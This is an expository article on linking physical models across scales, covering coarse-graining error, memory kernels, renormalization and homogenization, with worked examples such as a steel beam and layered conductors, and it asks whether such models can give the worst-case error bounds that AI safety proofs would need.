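# Linking scientific models across scales, and whether the result can support safety proofs

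## What it means to link models at different scales

Multiscale modelling describes one physical system with several models, each at its own level of detail, and links them so that the results of one feed into another. Materials scientists, chemists, biologists, engineers and climate researchers all use it for much the same reason: they have to answer questions about large things, but the laws they trust most describe very small ones.

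A *level of description* is a choice of variables and laws for a system, such as atoms with forces between them or a fluid with pressure and velocity. When two models describe the same system, the one with more detail is the *fine model* and the other is the *coarse model*.

### One beam, five models

Take an I-shaped steel beam, six metres long and about 300 kilograms in weight, resting on a support at each end. An engineer who wants to know how far it sags under a load at its middle can use a textbook formula:

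sag = P L³ / (48 E I)

Here P is the load, L is the length, I depends only on the shape of the cross-section, and E is the stiffness of steel, about 210 gigapascals. For a load of 6.7 tonnes, the sag is roughly 12 millimetres. The formula doesn't describe atoms, and E is the only number in it that depends on the material. Its value has to come from a laboratory measurement or a finer model.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Rough length | Rough time |
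|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons | electron density around the nuclei | 0.1 to 10 nanometres | femtoseconds to picoseconds |
| Atoms | position and velocity of every atom | nanometres to a micrometre | femtoseconds to about a microsecond |
| Crystal grains | shape and orientation of small crystals, and their flaws | 1 to 100 micrometres | microseconds to hours |
| Continuum | stress, strain and temperature at each point | millimetres and up | milliseconds to years |
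| Whole structure | loads, joints, sag | metres | hundredths of a second to decades |

At the smallest scale, electrons hold the iron together, and quantum mechanics governs them. Density functional theory, the usual method, calculates the energy of any arrangement of nuclei using the density of the electrons. The slope of that energy gives the forces on the atoms. Molecular dynamics then uses those forces to move the atoms by Newton's laws in tiny time steps.

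The atoms form crystals, which have flaws. The most important flaws for a beam are dislocations, lines along which rows of atoms fail to match up. When steel bends and stays bent, it is mostly because dislocations have moved. An ordinary piece of steel consists of many small crystals, called grains, whose structure depends on how the steel was processed. If hot steel cools fast, the iron switches to a different crystal arrangement before the carbon can get out, and the trapped carbon makes the metal hard. If it cools slowly, it forms layers of nearly pure iron and iron carbide. The same ingredients can therefore produce steel of very different strength. At the next scale up, engineers no longer model individual grains. They treat steel as a smooth material with a stress and a strain at each point, divide it into blocks called finite elements, and compute how the whole structure responds.

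### Why nobody simply runs the atoms

The other models are needed because the beam has too many atoms to simulate, even though the atomic model in principle already covers the grains and the beam. Iron weighs 55.85 grams per mole, and a mole is 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, so the beam contains about 3.2 × 10²⁷ atoms. Suo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy*, simulated 1.62 × 10¹² atoms on a Chinese supercomputer and showed that their code runs efficiently on 45,000 graphics processors. In iron, 1.62 × 10¹² atoms would form a cube less than three micrometres on a side.

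The beam has about two million billion times as many atoms, a gap of some 51 doublings. The number of atoms in the largest simulations has not been doubling quickly either. *Breaking the mold* (2024) dates the first trillion-atom simulation to 2008, and much of the computing power gained since then has gone into more accurate forces, which need more computation per atom. Even a copper beam of 10 cubic micrometres contains 847 billion atoms, according to *Atomistic-Continuum Coupling by Homogenization* (2026).

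Simulations that include electrons are limited to even smaller systems. Razakh et al. (2025) simulated 1.23 trillion atoms using forces from a neural network, but the quantum part of the same work covered only 15.4 million electrons. An iron atom has 26 electrons, so a cube of iron about 19 nanometres across contains that many.

Time is also a problem, because atoms vibrate so fast that molecular dynamics has to advance in steps of about one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), or 10¹⁵ steps for each second of the beam's life. AIwire reported in *Cerebras Sets New Record in Molecular Dynamics at 1.1M Simulations per Second* (2024) that a wafer-sized chip from Cerebras passed 1.1 million steps per second, 748 times the rate of the supercomputer Frontier. At that rate, one simulated second takes 29 years. Simulating fifty years of service would take about 45 billion years, more than three times the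 age of the universe.

That speed is for a speck of metal. An earlier run at 699,000 steps per second, described in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*, simulated 800,000 tantalum atoms. Adding processors increases the size of the sample that can be simulated much more than the length of time. Each processor can take its own block of metal, so the sample can keep growing, but neighbouring blocks have to exchange data at every step, as *Breaking the mold* points out, and no step can start before the previous one has finished.

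Real steel is also chemically complicated, since it contains manganese, chromium and other elements besides iron and carbon. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) notes that the record-size simulations it surveys, such as one with 20 billion carbon atoms, each used a force rule trained for that system alone. General-purpose force rules now cover molecules, metals and catalysts without retraining, but the one tested in the paper can handle at most tens of thousands of atoms per computing node.

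### How two levels join

So we have to move from the fine model to a coarse one. *Coarse-graining* means replacing many fine variables with fewer coarse ones and giving a rule for how the coarse ones change over time. For example, if one end of the beam is hot, we can divide the steel into millimetre cubes and average the random kinetic energy of the atoms in each cube. That average gives the cube's temperature, a single number that replaces the motions of nearly 10²⁰ atoms.

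Averaging is the easy half. Heat passes from cube to cube because atoms and electrons jostle one another, and the coarse model has no atoms or electrons left to do the jostling. It needs a substitute, and the standard one is Fourier's law:

heat flow = −k × (temperature gradient)

A *closure* is a rule that expresses the effect of unresolved variables in terms of the resolved ones, so that the coarse equations can be solved without further input from the finer scale. In heat conduction, for example, the conductivity k represents the combined effect of the unresolved microscopic motion.

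A closure this simple depends on *scale separation*, a wide gap in length or time between the fine processes and the coarse ones. An iron atom vibrates in roughly a tenth of a picosecond, while the beam swings in a few hundredths of a second. Hundreds of billions of atomic vibrations fit into one swing, so the atoms have time to settle into a local average. A crack is much harder to model because it opens between a handful of atoms at its tip, can grow as long as the beam is deep, and passes through every size in between.

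Models can be connected in two basic ways. *Sequential coupling* runs one model first and passes its results to the next. For example, an atomic model computes the stiffness of steel once, and the beam model uses that value from then on. *Concurrent coupling* runs the models together and exchanges information between them continually. For the crack, this could mean simulating individual atoms around the tip and using finite elements everywhere else, with forces and displacements passed across the boundary throughout the run. The boundary is an example of an *interface*, the place, variable list or time step at which two models exchange information.

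Linking models can save a great deal of computation. *Atomistic-Continuum Coupling by Homogenization* simulates the bending of a beam 10 micrometres long and 1 micrometre wide and high with 40 finite elements. A copper beam of the same volume contains 847 billion atoms. Homogenization uses a small sample of the fine structure, called a representative volume, to represent the material around it.

### The evolve-then-coarsen test

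Whether a link is any good comes down to a comparison between two routes from the same starting point. On one route, run the fine model for a while and then average the result. On the other, average first and then run the coarse model for the same length of time. A perfect link gives the same answer both ways, and any difference is the link's error. Write x for the fine starting state, F for running the fine model, C for coarse-graining and G for running the coarse model. Then

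error(x) = distance between C(F(x)) and G(C(x))

If the atomic model gives a temperature of 412 kelvin for a certain cube of the heated beam after a microsecond, and Fourier's law gives 409 kelvin, the error for that cube, starting state and duration is 3 kelvin.

The test is easiest to see in a toy system. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied rows of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. Under one of their rules, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. We can group the cells into pairs and count a pair as black only when both its cells are black. For every possible starting row, running the rule for two steps and then pairing the cells gives exactly the same result as pairing them first and then applying the same rule once to the pairs.

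The link breaks if a pair instead counts as black when *at least one* of its cells is black. An all-black row and a row that alternates black and white then have the same coarse description, with every pair black. But the first row stays black forever and the second turns entirely white after one step, so no coarse rule can be right about both. More generally, if two fine states have the same coarse description and their coarse futures are a distance D apart, every possible coarse rule is wrong by at least D/2 on at least one of them.

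Two steel beams can also have the same shape, temperature and load but yield at different stresses because one was once bent and then straightened. The usual fix is to add coarse variables, here the amount of past permanent deformation, until states with the same coarse description also behave the same way.

In physics an exact match is rare, so the useful quantity is the size of the mismatch. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define a "closure defect" as the largest mismatch over all the fine states under consideration:

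ε = the maximum of error(x) over every x in the set A

(Strictly, it is a supremum, the smallest number that no error exceeds.) They also show that if the match is exact for a single step, it can carry over to any number of steps. There is no such guarantee when ε is small but nonzero, because the coarse model may shrink or magnify each step's mismatch.

A coarse model can pass the test and still be useless. Liu and Zhang note that lumping every fine state into a single coarse state is perfectly consistent, but has no use. The test also compares the coarse model with the fine model, not with the beam, so it doesn't detect mistakes in the atomic forces. Researchers need the coarse model because they can't run the fine one at full size, so they can make the comparison directly only on small samples over short times. They then have to argue that the result extends to six metres and fifty years.

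### Where the error comes from

Error enters a linked model in four places. Discarded variables cause error when they still affect the outcome, as the earlier bend does in the straightened beam. Fitted parameters such as k contain errors from the measurements or finer calculations that produced them. Interfaces distort what crosses them, for instance when a sound wave leaving the region modeled atom by atom bounces off the edge of the finite elements, although the metal has no edge there. Solving the equations numerically adds error because a computer divides space and time into finite pieces, stops iterating before it reaches an exact solution, and rounds numbers.

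In *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, Smyl (2025) writes the total error as approximately the sum of structural, parameter and numerical errors, but warns that these overlap and often cannot be separated using data. For example, a modeller who has left out one path for heat can hide the omission by raising the thermal conductivity, k. The model then fits the current experiment but gives wrong predictions for a beam of a different shape.

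In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) argue that numerical errors generally act like a bias in a measuring instrument, not like random noise that mostly cancels. They call it unfounded to add up the variances of these errors as if the errors were random.

### Typical accuracy and worst-case bounds

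In AI safety, a *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which of those effects are acceptable. Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system meets such a specification. The proof would be about the world model, so it would apply to the world only as far as the model's error allows. It needs a bound on that error in every permitted situation, whereas most scientific models are trusted because of how well they work in typical situations.

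Performing well in tests is a very different standard from proof. Suppose an engineer checks a beam model on 10,000 load cases and finds an average error of 1%. One case in which the model is off by 100% adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to that average. Random testing has a similar limit. If the engineer tests 10,000 independent random cases and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That is excellent for most purposes, but unlike a proof, it doesn't rule out a failure.

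Ordinary validation compares a model with experiments, which cover only some conditions. For the other conditions, Roy and Oberkampf fit the disagreement between model and experiment seen in the tested conditions and extrapolate it, with a statistical interval around the result. This is much better than ignoring the problem, but the interval is reliable only to the extent that the new conditions resemble the tested ones. They list cases where model error is hard even to identify, including abnormal or hostile surroundings, misuse, and predictions about a complete system from data on its subsystems alone. A safety proof would have to cover many of these cases.

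A model can also be excellent at predicting one quantity and poor at predicting another in the same problem, as a committee of the US National Academies noted. The sag formula at the start predicts sag very well but cannot predict when a crack will start at a weld.

A worst-case error bound must be tight as well as true to support a safety proof. Suppose a beam must not sag more than 20 millimetres and the model predicts 12. If the error is guaranteed never to exceed 5 millimetres, the sag is at most 17 and the beam is proven to be within its limit. If the best available guarantee is 10 millimetres, the sag could be as much as 22 and the proof fails, even if the model is usually right to within half a millimetre.

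## How removing fine detail changes the equations that remain

When a coarse model misses the effect of a steel beam's past bending, one remedy is to add a coarse variable for that effect. Another is to keep the same variables and let the coarse equation depend on their past values as well as their present ones. The two remedies are closely related, as a system with only two variables can show.

### Two blocks and one thermometer

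Press two equal metal blocks together in a cool room. The first block has a thermometer and exchanges heat only with the second. The second has no thermometer and also leaks heat into the room. Write x and y for their temperatures above room temperature. In suitable units of time,

x′ = −x + y

y′ = x − d y

where the prime means rate of change. The number d says how fast the hidden block settles: it passes heat back to the first block at rate 1 and leaks it to the room at rate d − 1.

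To get rid of y, treat the history of x as known and solve the second equation:

y(t) = e^(−dt) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−d(t−s)) x(s) ds

The exponential gives the fraction still present at time t of the heat that entered the hidden block at an earlier time s. Putting this into the first equation gives

x′(t) = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−d(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−dt) y(0)

This equation is still exact. It has a term for the present value of x, an integral over all its past values, and a term left over from the hidden block's starting temperature. The function inside the integral is the *memory kernel*, which determines how strongly past values of the coarse variables affect their present rate of change. Here it is e^(−dt).

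If d is large, the kernel dies away before x has changed much. We can then replace x(s) by x(t) and take it out of the integral. The area under the kernel is 1/d, so

x′ ≈ −(1 − 1/d) x

This version has no memory, and x decays at the rate 1 − 1/d. A better version accounts for the slope of x during the short time the kernel lasts, which changes the rate to (1 − 1/d)/(1 + 1/d²). Solving the original pair of equations gives the true long-run rate.

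| d | Memoryless rate | Rate with first correction | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.382 |

This is what scale separation buys. With d = 10, dropping the memory costs about 1% of the rate, and with d = 2 it costs 31%. A wrong rate also does more damage the longer the run. If d = 2 and the blocks start at x = 1 and y = 0, then by t = 10 the memoryless equation gives 0.0067 and the true value is 0.0159. (For a system this small we can also guarantee a bound on the error in advance.)

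### The general equation

Robert Zwanzig in 1961 and Hazime Mori in 1965 published the general version of this elimination, now called the Mori-Zwanzig formalism. It works for any number of variables and for nonlinear laws. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) sets out the derivation in a few steps.

Let L be the operation that turns any quantity into its rate of change under the full dynamics. Running the full system for a time t is then e^(tL). Next choose a projection P, an operation that turns a function of all the variables into a function of the chosen ones alone. Wang and colleagues simply set the hidden variables to zero, while statistical physicists more often average over them. Write Q = 1 − P for whatever the projection throws away. The rate of change of a chosen variable x at time t splits into two parts:

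dx/dt = e^(tL) PLx + e^(tL) QLx

The first part depends only on the present values of the chosen variables. The second still involves the hidden ones. An algebraic rule called the Dyson identity breaks it up further:

e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) ds

Substituting this into the second part gives the Mori-Zwanzig equation:

dx/dt = e^(tL) PLx + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) QLx ds + e^(tQL) QLx

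These are the same three terms as before: present, past, and hidden starting values. We can check this with the two blocks. If P sets y to zero, then PLx = −x and QLx = y. Applying e^(sQL) to y gives e^(−ds) y, and applying PL to that gives e^(−ds) x, which is the kernel we found by hand.

The third term is usually called noise. Vijaywargiya and Biros (2026), in *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction*, point out that it is deterministic and is called noise only because it cannot be computed from the chosen variables alone. Modellers normally replace it with random numbers, which is an extra assumption.

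The equation for the coarse variables is exact, but approximations are still needed because e^(tQL) is hard to compute. It represents a fictitious evolution with the projected part removed at every instant. According to Wang and colleagues, computing it typically requires solving the full high-dimensional system, which coarse-graining was meant to avoid. Linear systems have a closed formula, but nonlinear ones generally don't. The integral also needs the whole stored history, so each step of a long run takes more computation than the one before.

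The equation is exact for any choice of variables, even a poor one such as the temperature of every third cube in the heated beam, so its exactness doesn't show that the variables were chosen well. A poor choice moves the difficulty into the kernel, which may then last as long as the process of interest and depend on the state of the system in complicated ways.

If the kernel is a single decaying exponential, we can replace the integral with one extra variable that obeys its own memoryless equation. For the blocks, that variable is y again. A kernel made of three exponentials needs three extra variables, which may not correspond to anything measurable. For kernels like these, adding variables and adding memory are equivalent ways to account for the removed detail.

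### Kernels learned from data

Researchers usually can't derive the memory kernel, so they estimate it from runs of the fine model. In *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig—reduced models for multiscale systems*, Williams, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) did this for Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow in which waves steepen while viscosity smooths them out. They described the flow as a sum of basic shapes, kept the first few, and used full simulations from a range of starting states to calculate kernels for the effect of the rest. They then tested the reduced model on a starting state outside that range. The average error was 6.6% without the kernels and 2.9% with them.

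The kernels lost their advantage towards the end of the run, and Williams and colleagues suspect that longer runs need something better than the linear kernels they used. The memory integral also required a time step about 100 times finer than the full simulation's. This offsets some of the computation saved by having fewer variables, and may well offset all of it in a problem this small.

They also tried a generative model, a neural network that uses only the current coarse state to draw the missing term at random from a learned distribution. It reduced the average error to 2.4% with 4 variables in place of 67. It took one-twentieth as many time steps as the full simulation, though each step needed 20 internal steps to generate the missing term. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the generative model has so far handled only one starting state.

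Protein folding is a harder test. A protein in water has thousands of atoms, but chemists often follow folding with a single number q, such as the fraction of the folded shape's contacts that are currently in place. They describe its motion with the *generalized Langevin equation*:

m q″ = −dU/dq − ∫₀ᵗ Γ(t−s) q′(s) ds + F(t)

Here m is an effective mass, U is the free energy at each value of q, and Γ is a memory kernel for friction. F is a random force whose size depends on Γ, because the same molecular motion both slows q and pushes it randomly.

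Klimek, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins*, extracted the friction memory kernel Γ from atomic simulations of three proteins and a short chain of nine alanine units. A sum of three exponentials fit the kernel well for each protein, and a sum of five did so for the chain. On average, each memory time was 9 to 21 times as long as the one before it, depending on the molecule.

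This hierarchy of memory times makes q diffuse more slowly than usual. For a while, its average squared distance from the starting point grows as t^α, with α below 1, rather than in proportion to time t as in ordinary diffusion. Klimek and colleagues predicted α from the kernel alone, ignoring the free energy, and compared the prediction with the atomic simulations.

| Molecule | α predicted from the kernel | α in the atomic simulation |
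|---|---|---|
| λ-repressor | 0.59 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| α3D | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.06 |
| Protein G | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| Alanine chain | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.41 ± 0.06 |

The two ranges overlap in every case except λ-repressor. Memoryless models did not reproduce the slow wandering at all, even when their friction varied along q. They were accurate only for times longer than the longest memory time, as the two blocks suggest.

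Leaving out memory can make a model's predictions too fast or too slow, so a modeller can't rely on a safety margin on one side. The memoryless blocks cool too fast. Sartore, Teichmann and Stock (2025), in *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics*, found an error in the same direction for a toy system of four states in a row, lumped into a left pair and a right pair. When jumps between the pairs were five times as likely as jumps within them, the memoryless model made the slowest relaxation time 87% too short. A memory kernel, cut off once it had mostly decayed, still left it 27% too short. But *Non-Markovianity increases transition path probability* (2025) describes a protein with a memory time of 3.3 microseconds, about as long as its folding time, for which the memoryless prediction is too slow.

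Another weakness of the generalized Langevin equation above is that its friction depends on elapsed time but not on q, so a tightly folded protein and a loose chain have the same drag. In *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics*, Tepper, Héry and colleagues (2026) let both the friction and the effective mass vary with q for six proteins. In five of them, friction peaked in the folded state. The new equation predicted folding and unfolding times notably better than the simpler one for three proteins and about equally well for two. It did slightly worse for λ-repressor, probably because errors in the simpler equation happen to cancel there.

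These are good results, but the kernels came from the same simulations used to check them. Those simulations were long enough to include the folding behaviour that the kernels reproduced, up to 1,154 microseconds in the study by Tepper and colleagues. The match shows that one coordinate and a kernel can summarise the folding, but not whether the same kernel would work at another temperature or after a mutation.

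A kernel can also reproduce averages well but get rare events wrong. She, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for data-driven construction of stochastic reduced models*, simulated a 16-atom chain and tracked the distance between its ends. An ordinary kernel reproduced the average velocity correlation well, but its predictions of how long the chain stays stretched were visibly wrong. A kernel that varied with the distance corrected this error.

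Results for turbulence are similar. In *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows*, de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network kernels on five million paths of particles carried by a turbulent fluid. The model's average squared acceleration was within 2% of the full simulation's, and the average fourth power, which gives much more weight to violent jolts, was within 14%. A memoryless network of the same size was less accurate on both the distribution of accelerations and their timing. Individual paths stayed accurate only for about as long as the fastest motions in the flow last, but the statistics stayed accurate for more than 100 times longer.

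Some researchers learn extra variables directly instead of using the kernel. In *Data-Driven Particle Dynamics* (2025), Hernández, Win and colleagues replaced each 51-bead star-shaped polymer with one particle that has an entropy as well as a position and velocity. The relative error in the velocity correlations was 0.14, compared with 4.0 for a standard memoryless model with fitted parameters. Each step took 6 milliseconds, compared with 74 for the full simulation.

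Vijaywargiya and Biros proved that, for linear systems, noise-free records of the chosen variables determine the kernel uniquely if the underlying laws stay constant in time and the starting values of the hidden variables are known. If the laws change over time, more than one kernel can fit the same records, and the modeller has to add an assumption, such as smoothness, to get a single answer.

### Removing detail again and again

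So far we have removed the hidden variables in one go. The *renormalization group*, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s, removes a little detail at a time and tracks how the law changes with each round. The simplest example is the Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets called spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbours tend to line up. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

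exp(K × the sum of s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)

where K is the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature. A cold chain has a large K.

Take the spin s₂, which sits between s₁ and s₃. To remove it, add up the probabilities for its two possible values. If s₁ and s₃ point the same way, the sum is 2 cosh(2K). If they point opposite ways, it is 2. Now look for a direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ that gives the same ratio. It has to satisfy e^(2K′) = cosh(2K), which is the same as

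tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Summing over the states of every second spin in a chain leaves a chain of the same kind, with half as many spins and a new coupling, K. If K starts at 1, repeating this step reduces it to about 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At large enough scales, the spins look independent. K shrinks toward zero from any finite starting value, so the chain can't become a permanent magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

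This step is exact, so the surviving spins have the same statistics as before. In one dimension, the survivors still interact only with their nearest neighbours, but in two dimensions new kinds of interaction appear. On a square grid each spin has four neighbours, and removing it couples all four together. Suppose K = 0.44 and we remove every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. The survivors then have a coupling of 0.27 between nearest neighbours, a new coupling of 0.14 across the diagonals, and a new coupling of −0.04 that involves four spins at once. The next round produces still more. Modellers have to truncate this growing list of interactions, just as they have to truncate the memory integral that results from removing fast variables.

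The result depends greatly on which terms we drop. If we keep only the nearest-neighbour coupling, K shrinks in every round whatever the temperature, so the grid never becomes a magnet, but Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 implies that it does at K = 0.4407. If we instead add the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one and drop only the four-spin term, the rule becomes K′ = (3/8) ln cosh(4K), which gives a transition at K = 0.507, 15% too high. Without Onsager's solution, it would be hard to tell from either calculation how large its error was.

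The value 0.507 is a *fixed point*, meaning that a round of removing detail leaves it unchanged. If K starts slightly below this value, it shrinks towards zero, the disordered state, and if it starts slightly above, it grows without limit, towards full alignment. A coupling is *relevant* if a small departure from the fixed point grows with each round, and *irrelevant* if the departure shrinks. Near 0.507, a departure in K grows by a factor of about 1.45 per round, so K is relevant. In the full problem, most details of the interactions are irrelevant. They shift the transition temperature, but their other effects fade as we zoom out.

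This explains *universality*, the fact that very different materials behave alike near certain transitions. If they differ only in irrelevant details, repeated coarse-graining takes them to the same fixed point. Carbon dioxide and water are an example. As either one approaches its critical temperature, the density difference between liquid and vapour vanishes in proportion to (T_c − T)^0.326, where T is the temperature and T_c its critical value. Magnets whose spins can point only up or down lose their magnetisation with the same exponent. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the problem and the range of the forces, but not on the chemistry. (Philosophers have used this in arguments about whether large-scale behaviour reduces to small-scale physics.)

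The exponents are also less sensitive to approximation than the location of the transition. Our truncated rule for the square grid misplaces the transition by 15%, but it gives 0.93 for the exponent that governs how far correlations between spins extend, compared with the exact value of 1.

However, universality doesn't determine T_c itself, which is 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide and 647 kelvin for water. It also doesn't determine the constant in front of the power law, or how close to T_c a material must be before the law applies. Far from a transition, it determines very little. A steel beam at room temperature is far from one, so an engineer still has to measure its stiffness, yield stress and thermal conductivity, or calculate them from the fine structure.

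## Effective equations for finely structured systems, and computing without them

Homogenization is the standard way to calculate a coarse coefficient from fine structure. It replaces a material whose properties vary over a small length ε, such as a laminate or a fibre composite, with a uniform material that behaves the same way at large scales. The coarse equation for the uniform material is called the *effective equation*, and its coefficients summarise the fine structure.

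### The cell problem

Take steady heat flow along a bar whose conductivity a repeats with period ε. The temperature u obeys

−(a(x/ε) u′)′ = f

where f is the heat supplied at each point. A computer can solve this directly, but the mesh has to be finer than ε, which is expensive, as *A numerical approach related to defect-type theories for some weakly random problems* (2010) points out. Suppose a cube one metre on a side has a pattern that repeats every tenth of a millimetre. With ten grid points per repeat, the cube needs 10¹⁵ of them.

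The way around this is to treat the position x in the bar and the position y = x/ε within the pattern as if they were independent. We look for a solution of the form

u = u₀(x, y) + ε u₁(x, y) + ε² u₂(x, y) + …

with every term periodic in y. A derivative along the bar now has two parts, ∂/∂x and (1/ε) ∂/∂y, so the heat equation breaks up into one equation for each power of ε. *The homogenization method for topology optimization of structures* (2019) goes through the same steps for an elastic membrane.

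The ε⁻² equation has only solutions that are constant in y, so u₀ depends on x alone. To leading order, the temperature doesn't follow the pattern. The ε⁻¹ equation gives u₁ = w(y) u₀′(x), where w solves the *cell problem*:

(a(y) (1 + w′(y)))′ = 0, with w periodic

Averaging the ε⁰ equation over one period removes u₂ and leaves the effective equation:

−a* u₀″ = f, where a* = the average of a(y) (1 + w′(y)) over one period

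The function w is called the corrector, and the problem that determines it no longer contains ε. In three dimensions there are three cell problems, one for each direction, and a* becomes a 3 × 3 matrix. For the metre cube, three problems with a thousand grid points each replace one problem with 10¹⁵ grid points.

### Layers of conductivity 1 and 100

In one dimension we can solve the cell problem by hand. It requires a(1 + w′) to be constant, and since w is periodic, w′ must average to zero. The constant is therefore the harmonic mean of the conductivity, and it is also a*. For equal layers of conductivity 1 and 100,

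a* = 2 / (1/1 + 1/100) = 1.98

For heat crossing the layers, the ordinary average of 50.5 is about 25 times too high, because the heat has to pass through every poor conductor. Heat flowing along the layers can flow through the good conductors, and the effective conductivity in that direction is 50.5.

Every other arrangement of the two materials in equal amounts gives a value between these two. A two-dimensional checkerboard, for example, gives exactly 10. So the proportions of a mixture don't determine its conductivity, and finding it requires solving the cell problem. According to *From Domain Decomposition to Homogenization Theory* (2018), explicit expressions for the effective coefficient exist only in one dimension or when the pattern is at least locally periodic.

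Suppose a wall 100 millimetres thick is made of one-millimetre layers, and one face is kept 100 kelvin hotter than the other. The effective equation predicts that the temperature falls by 1 kelvin per millimetre throughout. In the layered wall, it falls by 1.98 kelvin across each poor conductor and by 0.02 kelvin across each good one. The predicted and actual temperatures never differ by more than 0.98 kelvin, about 1% of the total drop. If the layers are ten times thinner, the greatest difference is ten times smaller.

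But the gradient in the poor conductors is 1.98 times the mean, however thin the layers are. This ratio increases as the poor conductors take up less of the thickness, reaching 50 when they make up only 1%.

The same equation describes a bar under tension, with stiffness in place of conductivity and strain in place of the temperature gradient. Suppose glue joints make up 1% of the bar's length and are a hundred times softer than the rest. The effective equation predicts the bar's extension correctly, but the strain in the glue is about 50 times the average. The equation alone therefore doesn't show whether the glue will break, because that depends on the local strain and the equation gives only the average.

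The peak can be recovered, since the local gradient is (1 + w′(y)) times the coarse one. An engineer who keeps w as well as a* can check it, though few do by default because the coarse calculation needs only a*. For smooth repeating patterns, Shen (2017), in *Lectures on Periodic Homogenization of Elliptic Systems*, also proves that the local gradient stays below a fixed multiple of its large-scale size, however small ε becomes. This bound can fail when the pattern isn't smooth. In the checkerboard, the idealised equation allows an infinite gradient at the corners where four squares meet, even though the effective conductivity is a moderate 10.

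### How large a sample has to be

A *representative volume element* is the smallest sample whose measured property represents the whole material. In a repeating pattern, one period is enough. For disordered materials, Rodney Hill wrote in 1963 that the sample must be typical of the mixture and contain enough grains or inclusions that the measured property doesn't depend on how the experimenter loads the sample's surface. A sample can also be too large, as when a sample of rock extends into a different stratum.

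The number of layers needed can be large. If layers are stacked at random, each equally likely to have conductivity 1 or 100, the thermal resistance of each layer is 1 or 0.01, and the average over n layers has a relative scatter of about 0.98/√n. The average for a stack of 100 layers is typically off by about 10%. Reducing the scatter to 1% takes about 9,600 layers, compared with two for the regular laminate.

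The required size also depends on the property. A stack large enough to represent the average doesn't represent the extremes, because the longest unbroken run of poor conductors keeps growing with the stack. That run is typically about 13 layers long in a stack of 10,000 and about 19 in a stack of a million.

Dang, Gorb and Jiménez Bolaños (2026), in *A point-free theory of quantitative homogenization*, prove a version of this for a random checkerboard that fills all of space. With probability one, the effective equation's worst-case error over all heat sources of a given strength stays above a fixed positive amount for every ε. This happens because an infinite random checkerboard contains one-colour patches of every size, and the conductivity around a source inside a big enough patch differs from the effective conductivity. For any given source, the error averaged over random checkerboards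 still goes to zero as ε does.

### How fast the error shrinks

For a repeating pattern, the temperature error is at most a constant times ε if the law is linear and the conductivity lies between two fixed positive limits. For a finite body, the standard theorem also needs a reasonably smooth boundary and a heat source that isn't concentrated at a point. The conductivity can have sudden jumps.

For random materials whose structure is correlated only over a limited distance, Dang and colleagues recover the known average rates, which depend on the number of dimensions. In one dimension the rate is √ε, as expected from the random stack, and they show it can't be improved.

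A separate error arises at the body's surface, where the correction εu₁ still oscillates and so doesn't match the temperature imposed there. The mismatch is only of size ε, but it has to disappear over a distance of about ε, so the predicted gradient in a thin layer near the surface is wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink as ε does. The root-mean-square gradient error over the whole body is of order √ε.

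| Setting | Order of the error | Size if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern, temperature | ε | 1% |
| Repeating pattern, corrected gradient, surface included | √ε | 10% |
| Random material, 1 dimension, temperature | √ε | 10% |
| Random material, 2 dimensions, temperature | ε √log(1/ε) | 2% |
| Random material, 3 dimensions, temperature | ε | 1% |

Shen gets the gradient error back down to order ε by using correctors that account for the boundary. Computing them requires solving the fine equation over the whole body, which homogenization is meant to avoid. This is a problem for the steel beam because a bent beam carries its greatest stress at its top and bottom surfaces.

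The last column of the table assumes that the constant in front is 1. The theorems establish that a constant exists and what it depends on, but generally not its value. A safety proof would need that value, so someone would still have to calculate it for the particular material and shape.

### Several scales, and no gap between them

Bone and many composites have structure within structure. The classical approach averages out the smallest scale first, then the next, and so on. With two fine scales, ε₁ and the smaller ε₂, the error is of order ε₁ + ε₂/ε₁, so neighbouring scales must be far apart, not just the largest and smallest.

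*Optimal convergence rates in multiscale elliptic homogenization* (Niu, Xu and Zhuge, 2025) gives an example in which ε₂ = ε₁/|log ε₁| and the error is of order 1/|log ε₁|. Even if the larger pattern is a millionth of the size of the body, 1/|log ε₁| is about 7%.

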